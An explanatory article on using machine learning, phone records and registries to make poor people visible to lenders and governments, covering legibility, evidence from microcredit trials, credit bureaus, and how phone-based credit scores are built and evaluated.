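# Making people visible to AI-driven lenders and governments, and who controls the records

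## What it means to make people visible to lenders and governments

Banks and government offices decide about people largely from documents such as repayment histories, payslips, land titles and register entries. Many people, most of them poor, have few such documents or none. Over roughly the past fifteen years, lenders and ministries have tried to make up for the missing documents with machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large numbers of past examples. They use it to estimate how likely someone is to repay, how poor a household is or what grows on a plot, based on phone logs, mobile-money payments, satellite images and farm registers. Supporters expect loans and public benefits to reach people whom the old paperwork missed, while critics expect the same data to end up with debt collectors, tax offices or the police.

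### One farmer, before and after

Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, worked with smallholders in rural Malawi who wanted seed and fertiliser on credit for half an acre of paprika, and with the lender they applied to, the state-owned Malawi Rural Finance Corporation. Only 6.7 percent of the farmers had held any formal loan in the previous year. The lender relied mostly on its local loan officers' memory of applicants, but officers moved between branches, and the typical one had spent thirteen years with the lender and only two at the current branch. In countries without a national ID system, an applicant may offer a health insurance number or a letter from the village leader as identification, so someone who has defaulted on one loan can apply for another under a new name. The lender's managers believed this happened often,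 but their evidence was anecdotal. This hurt honest farmers, because a good repayment record doesn't help a borrower whom nobody can connect with it.

An agriculture ministry without a farmer register has the same problem. Its staff may know from a sample survey roughly how many people in a district grow paprika, but they have to visit or ask the village leader to learn which plot a particular farmer works and whether anything is growing there.

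If the same farmer had a mobile phone in 2026, a lender could compute a credit score without meeting them, using airtime purchases, call frequency and mobile-money transfers. These are known as alternative data, meaning anything other than loan repayment history that a lender uses to judge a borrower. A ministry could issue the farmer an ID, link the plot to it and check the crop from satellite images, as India is doing with its farmer registry. Much would remain unrecorded. Buyers still pay for most farm produce in cash, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), a survey of nearly 150,000 adults, so the paprika sale, which a lender would most like to know about, may leave no trace on the phone.

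### Legibility, for plunder or public welfare

Legibility, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is how far an institution can identify, count and classify people and their property from its own records. In one of Scott's examples, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Claveria, ordered Filipinos in November 1849 to take permanent Hispanic surnames. Most had only baptismal names from a short list of saints, so officials could not tell them apart. Claveria gave each town a few pages from an alphabetical catalogue of names, and whole towns came to have surnames beginning with the same letter. Local officials were to keep a table of every resident's tribute, labour duties, age, marital status, occupation and exemptions, and to report changes monthly. Claveria thought the list of residents might cost 20,000 pesos and bring in 100,000 to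 200,000 a year.

To enforce the new names, he forbade priests and officials to accept any petition or deed that carried another name. This worked better than his order to schoolteachers, because few children went to school but many adults eventually needed a document. An ID can become compulsory in the same way today, without a law requiring it, once every office people rely on asks for it. Some local officials sent incomplete returns for the register or none at all, and clerks rarely wrote the old name beside the new one, so the state lost the link to its earlier property and tax records. Even so, by the twentieth century most Filipinos had names from the catalogue.

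The purpose of that exercise was taxation. Scott does not argue against records as such, though readers often think he does. He writes that an illegible society obstructs any effective intervention, "whether the purpose of that intervention is plunder or public welfare". Universal vaccination, for example, needs a list of people. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), he imagines a driver bleeding after a crash on what locals call the Durham Road. Several towns around Durham, Connecticut, have a road of that name, so the ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name for it, Route 77.

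One of Scott's examples is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The office worked from compulsory declarations, the business registry and an unusually complete population registry. The occupiers eventually deported sixty-five thousand of the city's Jews. Scott points out that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them, so the quality of a registry does not determine what its next holder will do with it.

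The economist Brad DeLong argued more forcefully for visibility in *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), a reply to Scott. In the late Roman empire, he writes, the landlord Flavius Apion kept armed men who beat tenants when they displeased him. The emperor Justinian knew too little about the countryside to stop this, and DeLong doubts that the tenants experienced the emperor's ignorance as freedom. This is a strong point, but Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, as DeLong notes, so better records would have passed through Apion's hands. Visibility to a distant authority protects people from a local boss only when the boss does not control the records. Scott partly concedes this when he writes that legibility breaks local monopolies of information and creates new advantages for those at the top.

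He also extends the argument to large firms, but says that for capitalists, simplification must pay. A state may register people it will never earn anything from, but a lender will not, so the economics of lending matters here.

### Why missing records shut people out of credit

Suppose a lender pays 10 percent a season for the money it lends. Half its applicants are safe farmers, who repay 98 times in 100, and half are risky farmers, who repay 70 times in 100. Those who default repay nothing. If the lender could tell the two groups apart, it would break even by charging safe farmers about 12 percent and risky ones about 57 percent. Because it cannot, it has to charge everyone about 31 percent to cover the average loss.

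Suppose also that a safe farmer's crop returns 25 percent on the money put into it. At an interest rate of 31 percent, the safe farmers stay away. Only risky farmers still apply, so the lender has to charge 57 percent, and if a risky farmer's crop returns 50 percent in a good season, nobody borrows. If the lender cut the rate to 25 percent to bring the safe farmers back, it would lose money on the pool. Lending therefore stops, even to the safe farmers, whose loans were the only ones worth making.

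Economists call this adverse selection. Loan terms that cover the risk of an average borrower drive away good borrowers. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) argue that because a higher interest rate worsens the mix of applicants, a lender may do better to keep the rate down and turn some applicants away, even those willing to pay more.

Moral hazard arises after the loan is made, when the lender cannot watch the borrower. A farmer can use fertiliser meant for paprika on another crop, neglect the field, or bring in a good harvest and keep the proceeds instead of repaying. Lenders protect themselves with collateral, visits, group guarantees in which neighbours answer for each other's debts, and credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from lenders and sell reports or scores based on them. But poor farmers have little collateral, visits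 cost more than the lender earns on a small loan, and a bureau is useless if nobody can match a record to an applicant.

The Malawi experiment tested that last obstacle on its own. Giné and colleagues took fingerprints from a randomly chosen group of loan applicants and told them that their credit histories could reach other lenders, though the country had no credit bureau. Among the fifth of borrowers with the highest predicted risk, fingerprinted farmers repaid 92.2 percent of what they owed within two months of the due date, compared with 66.7 percent in the comparison group. Fingerprinting made no difference to repayment among the other four fifths.

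Fingerprinting also led farmers to take smaller loans, which fits a reduction in adverse selection, and the riskiest farmers diverted fewer inputs away from the paprika, which fits a reduction in moral hazard. Loan officers approved and monitored both groups alike, so the change came from the borrowers. The researchers estimated that the benefits were 2.34 times the costs. Giving borrowers an identity they could not change was enough to produce these results without credit scoring. Repayment measures success for the lender, though, and a farmer who repays because default now has worse consequences may or may not be better off.

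About 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile-money provider, according to the World Bank. Nearly 900 million of them own a phone, and 530 million own a smartphone, which explains the appeal of phone data. People with accounts may still lack a credit history. Singhal and ElShazly (2026) put the number of people without an adequate credit history at 3 billion in *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. In low- and middle-income countries, only about a quarter of adults used formal credit in the past year, and another 35 percent relied on informal sources such as family and friends.

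Two other findings in the same survey are reasons for modest expectations. The most common reason people give for not having an account is that they have too little money to need one, and no scoring method changes that. In low- and middle-income countries, 31 percent of people without accounts also have no phone of any kind, and in South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa the share is about half.

### Record, inference and decision

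Getting from a farmer's phone to a loan involves a record, an inference and a decision. The record is what a person or device wrote down, such as a transfer of a given sum on a given day, a fingerprint or the boundary of a plot. The inference is a claim that goes beyond the record, such as "this person will probably repay" or "this plot is under wheat". The decision is what the institution then does. Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, separates the three unusually clearly. Its records are mobile-money data, its inference is a machine-learned score, and its decision is to approve very small loans automatically when the score exceeds 0.9.

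Most lenders automate less than that. Singhal and ElShazly, who mapped 448 firms in this business, found fully autonomous models rare.

| Scheme | Record | Inference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi Rural Finance Corporation (experiment) | Fingerprint and repayment history | None, beyond matching the person | Lender offers further loans or refuses them |
| Grameen Foundation, Uganda | Ledgers of savings groups | None | Fixed rules on eligibility |
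| Manda, Argentina | Transactions | Software sorts each transaction into a category | Fixed thresholds |
| Eshandi, Zambia | Mobile-money data | Machine-learned score | Automatic approval above 0.9 |

They are worth keeping apart because they fail independently and need different repairs. Records fail when they attach to the wrong person or to nobody. For example, *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an ethnography of credit scoring in Kenya, reports that borrowers change SIM cards to manage their debts. A lender that identifies borrowers by phone number then loses track of them.

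Inferences from accurate records can still be wrong. One phone-based lender lacked suitable training data for an East African country, so it used datasets from a neighbouring market, and its early scores reflected how people there had behaved. Facebook had plenty of data on its users, yet 27 percent of them felt that its advertising categories misrepresented them, and it had assigned no categories to another 11 percent, according to a 2019 Pew survey cited in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024).

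A decision can be wrong even when the record and the inference are both correct. If Eshandi lowered its cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8, more people would get loans even though the company knew nothing new about them. The right cut-off depends on how much loss a lender will accept, which more accurate records or predictions can't determine. So a person who wants to object needs to know whether to correct a fact, dispute a prediction or challenge a policy.

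### What machine learning changes

To make Claveria's register, somebody had to visit the towns, assign the names and fill in the columns, and the reluctance of local officials limited what he got. The new methods mostly use records that already exist, such as those a phone company keeps to bill its customers or the images a satellite takes as it passes overhead.

*Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a move by governments from statistics to AI, with shifts in the data, the categories and the reasoning. Sensors and apps produce data continuously, without the samples and preset questions that statistical offices use. Officials used to sort people by variables they had defined, such as age or occupation. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, instead groups people by whatever combination of features best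 predicts the outcome. Numerical weights that engineers fit to past cases replace if-then rules such as "under one hectare, pay the subsidy". In one of the paper's examples, a city pilot, health inspectors chose which restaurants to inspect based on residents' Google searches about symptoms of food poisoning.

One worry is that citizens, who can dispute a category that officials have defined, can hardly dispute one that nobody has named. Removing sensitive information from a record also does not keep it out of a model's inferences. Amazon took applicants' gender out of the data for a hiring model, but the model still inferred it from subtle cues and rejected women. Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, likewise suspect that a state run on such data may be less accountable than its predecessor, despite promises of transparency.

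Törnberg and colleagues also take up the idea that a state no longer has to flatten society into standard categories to make it legible. That is plausible for restaurant inspections, since nobody needs to know who did the searching. It fits loans and subsidies badly, because money has to reach a particular person and a default has to follow that person to the next lender. In Malawi, defaults did not follow borrowers in this way before fingerprinting. Scoring people for loans or subsidies therefore still requires an identifier, such as an ID number or a registered SIM, that works much like Claveria's surnames. Törnberg and colleagues present the two ways of governing as ideal types and say that they coexist.

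It now costs lenders and ministries much less to turn a record made for one purpose into a judgement about an individual for another. Once a company holds the logs and has a working model, each further judgement costs almost nothing, and the person judged need not fill in a form or even know about it. This makes it worth offering emergency loans of $10 or $20, on which a single visit by a loan officer would use up the interest. It also removes an obstacle to reusing records, because a database can be used again without clerks like Claveria's, who could delay a second register.

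### The order of decisions

Anyone who runs such a scheme has seven decisions to make, and a mistake in an early one is hard to repair later.

1. Whether the loan or subsidy would do much for the people now missing from the records. If it would not, a better score only delivers a weak benefit more efficiently.
2. Which records to use, and how to build the score or the register from them.
3. How to test whether people gain, with a comparison group and with measures other than repayment.
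4. How to find those whom the records omit or misdescribe, starting with people who have no phone.
5. How to ask for consent. Participants in a pilot have to agree before it begins. Everybody else can give a meaningful answer only once the operator can tell them what they would get in return.
6. Who holds the records, and to whom that holder may pass them.
7. How to stop anyone from using the records against the people in them, on the assumption that some later owner, creditor or government will want to, as Amsterdam's occupiers did.

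## Check the likely benefit first: what the microcredit trials found

Most schemes that score or register people for loans rest on the claim that credit will raise their incomes. Microcredit (small loans without collateral to poor borrowers) is the best test of this claim because researchers ran randomised trials of it on four continents before phone lending became common. The gains were much smaller than supporters had promised.

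### How lenders managed without records

According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Evidence on Microcredit*, microcredit began as an experiment in Bangladeshi villages in the 1970s. Muhammad Yunus founded the Grameen Bank there, and it relied on neighbours' knowledge of one another in place of the missing records. Borrowers formed groups in which each member was responsible for the others' debts, an arrangement called joint liability. Members therefore had a reason to keep out people they knew to be unreliable and to press anyone who fell behind. They typically met a loan officer every week and paid their instalments in front of one another. Lenders started people on very small loans and gave larger ones to those who repaid, so a defaulter stood to lose years of future credit.

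In practice, lenders did not always enforce the group guarantee. The Malawi Rural Finance Corporation told its paprika farmers that they were jointly liable, but it punished only the individuals who defaulted. In Guatemala, loan officers at the microfinance lender Genesis often did not punish the whole group because they knew which member had caused the trouble. Repayment therefore depended largely on the loan officers and the promise of another loan.

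Loan officers are expensive. Genesis used detailed application forms and visited each applicant's home and business. Its funds cost 17 percent a year, it lent at 25 percent, and its loans lasted ten months on average, so its margin was about 6.6 percent of each loan. Members of its communal banks, the larger of its two kinds of joint-liability group, borrowed $324 each. That left roughly $21 per borrower to cover the officer's time, paperwork, offices and defaults. At the same margin, a $117 paprika loan in Malawi would leave less than $8.

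The method also depended on borrowers having no other lender. Once several lenders work in the same town, someone who defaults with one can apply to the next. Microcredit had started out without credit records. Microlenders began to organise credit bureaus to deal with this problem, according to J-PAL's *Providing Credit Information to Borrowers to Improve Repayment in Guatemala*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials.

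### Seven trials on four continents

The United Nations made 2005 the International Year of Microcredit, and Yunus and the Grameen Bank won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. The evidence that the loans reduced poverty was then largely anecdotal. In 2015 the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman introduced a set of six randomised evaluations that together followed more than 37,000 people in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco.

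In five of the countries, researchers chose at random which villages or neighbourhoods a lender would enter, and one to four years later they compared households there with households in places it had not entered. In Bosnia, the lender instead lent to a random selection of applicants it would otherwise have narrowly turned down. Karlan and Zinman had used a similar design in the Philippines in 2011, and reviewers often count that trial as a seventh. The table gives the terms Meager (2019) compiled in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*.

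| Country | What the lender did in the treated group | Yearly interest | Loan size, % of average national income | Length of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Lent to applicants just below the bar | 22% | 9% | 14 months |
| Ethiopia | Opened branches | 12% | 118% | 36 months |
| India | Opened branches | 24% | 22% | 40 months |
| Mexico | Opened branches and promoted loans | 100% | 6% | 16 months |
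| Mongolia | Opened branches, aimed at likely borrowers | 24% | 36% | 19 months |
| Morocco | Opened branches | 13.5% | 21% | 24 months |
| Philippines | Lent to applicants near the bar | 63% | 24% | 36 months |

Fewer people wanted the loans than the lenders had forecast. *Where Credit is Due* (Angelucci, Banerjee and colleagues, 2015) reports that between 13 and 31 percent of the people offered a loan in Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Morocco took one. Multiplying the number of adults without a credit history by an average loan can therefore overstate unmet demand.

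Some borrowers put more money into a business. Business ownership rose in Bosnia and Mongolia, and six of the seven trials found some sign of business expansion. But the extra investment rarely produced extra profit, and average household income did not rise significantly in any of the trials. Supporters had also expected loans to strengthen women's position in the household, since many lenders lent mainly to women. Four trials measured this, and only one found an improvement. Six measured children's schooling, and none found an increase.

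The trials did not support critics' warnings of debt traps either. Angelucci and colleagues report no widespread harm, even where interest rates were high or borrowers were solely responsible for their debts. They also think that credit gave households more freedom in how they earned and spent money and coped with risk. That benefit is real but hard to put in a business case. In 2018 the American aid agency USAID cited these trials when it moved away from traditional microfinance towards programmes that tackle several problems of very poor households at once.

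### What pooling the trials adds

"No significant effect" can mean that a loan does nothing, or that a trial was too small to detect a modest gain. Profits of tiny businesses vary so widely between households that a gain of a few dollars is easy to miss. In the comparison groups of these trials, the average household made a profit of about $95 a fortnight, with a standard deviation of $160. (All of Meager's dollar figures are adjusted for local prices.)

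An obvious remedy is to combine the trials, but the method matters. Someone who treats all seven as measurements of one identical effect will be too confident about what happens in an eighth country, while someone who reads each trial separately will mistake chance differences for real ones. Meager used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which falls between these extremes. It treats each trial's result as the true effect in that place plus sampling error, assumes that the true effects vary around a common average, and uses the data to estimate how much they vary.

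In the simplest version of the model, the estimate for each place moves towards the common average by the fraction

ω = s² / (s² + σ²)

where s is the standard error of that trial and σ is the spread of the true effects. Suppose that the common average is $7, that σ is $10, and that one trial reports a gain of $20 with a standard error of $10. Then ω is one half, and the best estimate for that place is $13.50. If the standard error were $30, ω would be 0.9 and the estimate would drop to $8.30, because such an imprecise trial says little about its own location.

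Meager estimated that access to microcredit raised household profit by about $7 a fortnight, with a 95 percent interval from a $3 decrease to a $24.50 increase. She put the chance that the average effect is negative at about 15 percent, and the chance that it exceeds $13 at no more than 15 percent. She estimated that household consumption rose by $3.40, again with an interval that includes zero. She concluded that the impact is unlikely to be transformative and may be negligible.

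Pooling the trials did not reveal significant gains in business size and profit, partly because the most precise trials had the effects closest to zero. Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman had guessed that it would, after looking over the separate results. They had also thought it a robust finding that borrowers spent less on "temptation" goods and celebrations, but that result did not hold up when the trials were pooled either.

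Meager also found that about 60 percent of the apparent variation in results between the seven countries was sampling noise, so a trial in one country is a better guide to another than earlier reviewers had believed.

These averages include everyone who was offered credit, and most people in the branch trials never borrowed, so the gain per borrower could be larger. If only a fifth of households take a loan, an average gain of $7 per household could mean $35 per borrower. But in Bosnia and the Philippines, more than 80 percent of the people offered loans took them, and the effects were not reliably larger. Those two trials also come closest to what a new credit score does, which is to let people who would have narrowly been turned down get a loan.

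### Households that already had a business

The average effect does not apply to all households, which matters for design. Among households with no business before the lender arrived, spending and revenue rose, but the effect on profit was almost exactly zero in every country Meager could check, which was all but the Philippines. She suggests that new owners may need time to learn, or that the usual loan contract discourages the slow and risky investments a new business needs. A borrower with an instalment due next week would struggle to make an investment that takes a year to pay off.

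Households that already ran a business gained more on average, though the results varied widely, and in some places the estimate was large and negative. The most favourable result came from the Indian trial, in Hyderabad. Six years after the lender arrived, Banerjee, Emily Breza, Esther Duflo and Cynthia Kinnan found that households whose business predated the lender had 35 percent more business assets and twice the revenue of similar households in the comparison neighbourhoods. They found almost no effect on everyone else. Meager's analysis is a reason not to expect the same gains everywhere, but the Hyderabad follow-up suggests that a survey after one or two years may come too early to measure the effects.

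Lower interest rates and smaller loans were also associated with somewhat better results across the trials. This is a hint at most, because there were only seven trials and the lenders differed in at least that many ways.

### Fingerprints in Malawi: the lender gained

A scheme that aims to improve the records of people who can already borrow needs different evidence. In the Malawi trial, fingerprinting led the riskiest borrowers to repay far more. Farmers could apply for the same loan whether or not they were fingerprinted, and Giné and colleagues gave all 214 farmers' clubs the same talk about why a credit history matters.

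J-PAL's *Borrower Responses to Fingerprinting for Loan Enforcement in Malawi* puts the lender's net benefit at $1.94 per farmer fingerprinted, which implies a cost of about $1.45 per farmer.

It is much less clear that the farmers benefited. The lender treated both groups' applications alike, so fingerprinting didn't get credit for anyone who would otherwise have gone without. Among the riskiest fifth of borrowers, the average unpaid balance fell by about $50, about $18 of it because their loans were smaller. The researchers think that without fingerprinting some of these farmers sold or bartered the seed and fertiliser they had received on credit. Using these supplies on their paprika instead may have left them better off, but nobody knows whether it did. The estimated rise in farm profits across all borrowers was about $79, with a standard error of $97.

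To rank farmers in the trial by risk, the researchers built a simple credit score from the repayment of farmers who had not been fingerprinted. Age, education, past default and other personal details explained 5 percent of the variation in repayment. Adding the locality and the week in which staff first visited the club raised this to 46 percent. Each locality had its own loan officer, so the increase may reflect the officer, the harvest or the village. Whatever the cause, a lender with a detailed file on each person can still lack most of the information that predicts repayment.

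### A credit bureau in Guatemala: some borrowers lost

Guatemala's three major microlenders set up a credit bureau called Crediref in 2001 because defaults were rising. Genesis, one of the three, connected its 39 branches in stages up to January 2003 and did not tell its borrowers. When researchers surveyed 184 clients that summer, none knew that lenders were sharing information. An early study by Luoto and McIntosh (2005) found that arrears fell by 2 to 3.5 percentage points within six months of a branch joining, with the largest falls where repayment had been worst.

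de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2009), in *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information*, then separated what happened when the lender could see more from what happened when borrowers found out. For the lender's side they compared branches before and after connection. Genesis had not randomised the order, but they found no sign that branches connected early had been on a different course. For the borrowers' side they ran a course in 2004 that explained the bureau to randomly chosen groups.

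Before branches connected to the credit bureau, 51 percent of individual borrowers left after a loan and 42 percent were new. Both figures rose by about 14 percentage points after connection. The new clients had 24 percent fewer first loans with substantial late fees and were 53 percent more likely to borrow again. Each branch lent about $24,000 more a month, and the equipment paid for itself in 14 months.

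The borrowers who left were disproportionately men and people with more schooling, who had tended to repay worse. Some may have left by choice, since the data do not separate them from borrowers Genesis refused. Members of small joint-liability groups were 19 percentage points more likely to drop out, and the average group shrank from 4.3 members to 2.7. Crediref reported only how a group had repaid as a whole, so the next lender saw a poor record even for a reliable member of a group that had repaid badly.

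After the course, the pattern for women reversed. Women's share of the people leaving the small groups rose by 17 percentage points, although the numbers are small. J-PAL concludes that weaker borrowers, particularly women, were screened out. Genesis's own screening had favoured women, but their fellow members dropped them after learning what other lenders could see. The likely reason is that Crediref listed arrears month by month, and women were somewhat more likely than men to miss a small payment midway through a loan, though less likely to be more than two months behind. A bureau that reported only serious arrears would probably have made women look like the safer borrowers.

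Communal bank members who were trained about the credit bureau were a third more likely to start borrowing from other lenders, which is what supporters of credit bureaus hope for. But the less experienced members among them then fell behind on those outside loans. De Janvry and colleagues suspect that the bureau opened up credit to new borrowers too fast. They used records from Genesis and Crediref, so they could not measure the effect on household incomes.

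### When lending stopped in Andhra Pradesh

The strongest evidence that credit matters more than the trials suggest comes from Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where the state government abruptly halted microlending with an emergency ordinance in October 2010. Lenders had been accused of overburdening poor households with debt. A committee set up after the crisis recommended a credit bureau and a code of customer protection.

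Breza and Kinnan studied the consequences in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (2021). Lenders with many loans in Andhra Pradesh ran short of money and cut lending in other states too, so some distant districts lost credit for reasons unrelated to their own economies. In those districts, daily wages for casual work, household earnings and household consumption all fell. Wages fell more in work that serves local customers than in farming, which suggests that borrowers' local spending had been supporting other people's incomes.

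A trial that compares neighbouring areas can miss benefits that spread between them. If borrowers' spending raises wages across a whole district, households in the comparison areas earn more too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

The fall in wages may not match the gain that new lending would bring. A family that counted on its next loan suffers when the lender closes, even if earlier loans never made it richer. Breza and Kinnan also measured the loss of a large part of a credit market, whereas a new score usually adds some borrowers to an existing one. Their study makes a good case against shutting lenders down overnight, but it gives weaker support to the income forecasts in a proposal for a new scoring system.

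### What a designer may reasonably assume

For a scheme that opens ordinary microcredit to people who could not get it, the sensible starting figure is Meager's estimate of $7 a fortnight in added profit per household offered loans, or about $180 a year. Across 10,000 households that comes to $1.8 million a year in price-adjusted dollars. Meager also estimated the effect in a new place that resembles those already studied. It has an even chance of lying between zero and $11 a fortnight, a one in four chance of being negative and a one in four chance of exceeding $11.

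The estimated benefit should be zero for households without a business. A designer who expects better results with established businesses should test that in a local trial before relying on it. Wages may rise for non-borrowers, but the base case should not include this. Where better records only help a lender manage its existing customers, the benefit is probably a few dollars per borrower, judging by the Malawi figures. The lender will keep that money unless it commits to lower rates or more loans. Genesis did not change its interest rates in the short run. Phone loans are so much smaller and shorter that they need their own trials.

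Anyone approving a scheme can use this to check the proposal. If profits must rise by more than $11 a fortnight for the benefits to outweigh the costs and the risks to the people in the records, the scheme has about a one in four chance of being worthwhile.

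## Build a credit score for people without a credit history

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, based on how similar people repaid in the past. Ordinary scores rely on earlier loans, so people who have never borrowed from a bank don't have a score. Björkegren and Grissen (2019) showed in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* that phone records could be used to score them instead. The researchers worked with a telecom company in a middle-income South American country where 34 percent of adults had a bank account and 89 percent of households had a mobile phone.

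This is the founding study of phone-based scoring. Björkegren had proposed the method in 2010, and lenders began using it before the final paper came out. Grissen had worked for Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a credit-scoring company that found the telecom and helped supply the data, so the study was not entirely independent of the industry.

A designer today still has to go through the same steps. A more recent example is RappiCard, a Mexican credit card company owned jointly by the bank Banorte and the delivery app Rappi. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) built a score for RappiCard applicants who had no credit bureau score.

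### Choose records that applicants already have

For each call and text message, the telecom's records included the other party's number, the time, the length of the call and the phone mast that handled it. Such metadata describes a call or message without including its content. The researchers had no data on airtime purchases, account balances or mobile money, and they expected a lender with that data to do better.

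Most lenders now have transaction data. It was the most common input among the firms that Singhal and ElShazly mapped, and it came from mobile money, digital wallets, card terminals and bank statements. These records show money coming in and going out, which is closer to what a lender wants to know than the indirect evidence in a call log.

RappiCard combined several sources of data. It knew each applicant's device, operating system and email provider, which credit scorers call a digital footprint. It had a record of every item the applicant had ordered through the app and whether they paid in cash. It also had a score that the credit bureau gives people without a credit history, based on public statistics about where they live, and another that a data company had computed from phone records.

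The records used to build a credit score largely determine whom it can reach. The cardholders in the RappiCard study were 25 years old on average, and all had a smartphone and a delivery account. Even an accurate score built on their records doesn't help a smallholder with a basic phone.

Another problem is that phone records describe an account rather than a person. If a family shares a phone, the lender gets one score for all of them. If someone swaps SIM cards to get cheap calls on each network, each operator records only part of their phone use. Björkegren and Grissen argue that neither habit biases the score as long as people share phones and swap SIM cards as much when the lender uses the score as they did when it collected the data. That is a fair assumption for a first pilot, but it becomes doubtful once people know that lending a phone to a cousin may affect their credit.

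The researchers counted how many contacts a subscriber had and how evenly calls were spread among them. They ignored who the contacts were, because they were reluctant to let people's friends affect their chances of a loan.

### Obtain repayment outcomes, including from people you would refuse

A model can only link behaviour to repayment if the lender has examples of people who repaid and people who did not. The telecom created these examples by phoning selected prepaid customers, who pay before they call, and offering them a postpaid plan with lower rates and about $30 of credit a month. Of the 7,068 who accepted, 11% defaulted, meaning they were more than 15 days late with a bill. The company cancelled their service and reported them to the credit bureau.

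The definition of default matters. RappiCard counted only people more than 60 days overdue, so someone who paid on day 20 would be a defaulter in the South American data and a good customer in the Mexican data. A designer whose borrowers have irregular incomes should consider whether the score needs to predict short delays or only longer ones.

Every lender has missing labels, because it sees repayment only for people it chose to lend to. Suppose a lender used to refuse market traders unless a loan officer knew them personally. The few traders in its records will have repaid well, since the officer picked them. A model trained on those records will treat being a market trader as a sign of low risk, and the lender will discover the error only after lending to traders no officer knows.

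The South American telecom largely avoided this because it wanted to find out how risky different customers were. It invited people with good credit files, bad ones and none at all, and 41 percent of those in the data had a bureau score close to the worst possible. But it invited only heavy phone users, and Björkegren and Grissen could not obtain the selection rule or any data on the people it left out. To test whether the method would work for lighter users, they randomly deleted calls and texts from their data. Accuracy began to fall only when the remaining activity was worth about $1 a month.

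RappiCard's data are more typical of what lenders have. In a sample of 686,277 applicants without an ordinary score, the company had used simple rules to approve 136,062, or about one in five. Nobody knows how the rest would have repaid, so the accuracy figures from Mexico cover only approved applicants. Chioda and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the approval rules may have hidden some of the differences between men and women.

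Statisticians can estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved from accepted applicants with similar data, but this assumes that the two groups differ only in ways recorded in the data, which is in doubt. It is more reliable to lend to a random sample of the people whom the lender would normally refuse, as RappiCard planned to do after it adopted the new model. If a lender lends $50 each to 500 such people and 30 percent repay nothing, it loses $7,500 before counting any fees from the others. In return, it learns whether its refusals are right. An auditor should ask for the result and be suspicious of a lender that has never run the test.

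### Turn the records into indicators

A call log is a long list of events, but a model needs one row of numbers per person. Björkegren and Grissen converted the logs in three steps. They first labelled each event with characteristics such as the hour, whether it was a holiday and which mast handled it. They then counted or added up each person's events by characteristic, for instance calls in each hour of the day or minutes spoken with each contact. Finally, they summarised each set of totals by its average, spread, trend over the weeks and any repeating pattern. They also calculated the distances between the places where each person used the phone.

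This produced about 5,500 indicators per person, roughly 4,000 of which measured variation. They chose types of indicator with a plausible connection to repayment. For example, someone whose phone use follows a monthly cycle may have a salary, and someone whose calls people return may have friends to turn to. They did this partly because a model that searches through arbitrary indicators with limited data will find some that match repayment by chance. Lenders were also wary of a score that nobody could explain.

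No single indicator predicted repayment well. The strongest was how far one regular rhythm dominated a person's texting. Its absolute correlation with repayment was 0.16, so on its own it accounted for 2.6 percent of the variation in repayment. The credit bureau's summary score had a correlation of only 0.07, about the same as the customer's age. Most of the customers had a bureau file, but it was usually thin, and only 16 percent had three or more companies reporting on them.

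About 780 of the 7,068 people defaulted (11 percent), so the researchers had seven indicators for every defaulter. With that many, a model can fit past data almost perfectly and still fail to predict future defaults. The rest of the procedure is mostly meant to prevent this.

### Train the model and measure its accuracy

Björkegren and Grissen trained two standard kinds of model. A logistic regression adds up weighted indicators and converts the total into a probability, and they used a procedure that kept only the useful indicators. A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. To test the models, they split the customers at random into five parts, trained on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every customer had a prediction from a model trained without their outcome.

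They summarised accuracy with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model predicted default risks of 30 and 12 percent for two people who defaulted, and 20, 10 and 5 percent for three who repaid. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The model gives the defaulter the higher risk in five of them and gets one wrong, the pair with 12 and 20 percent, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

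Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it would stay the same if every predicted risk in the example were twice as high. It doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are right, so a lender that sets its fees from them has to check that separately, by comparing the predicted default rate with the actual one in each band of scores.

In the South American data, the phone models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models built on credit bureau files. The phone models did about as well for the 1,025 customers with no bureau file as for everybody else, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.77. Adding bureau data to the best phone model raised its AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77. Björkegren and Grissen found that published AUCs for traditional scores in richer countries ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. The bureau models in the South American data predicted poorly, so the result does not mean that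 phone data would beat a full credit history.

In Mexico, Chioda and colleagues used XGBoost, which also combines many decision trees but builds them one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They got an AUC of 0.752 without any ordinary credit score. They then removed one data source at a time to measure its contribution. The digital footprint contributed the most, 0.044, followed by delivery orders at 0.028. The neighbourhood score and limited credit history together added 0.016, a data company's score based on phone records added 0.009, and neighbourhood census data added almost nothing.

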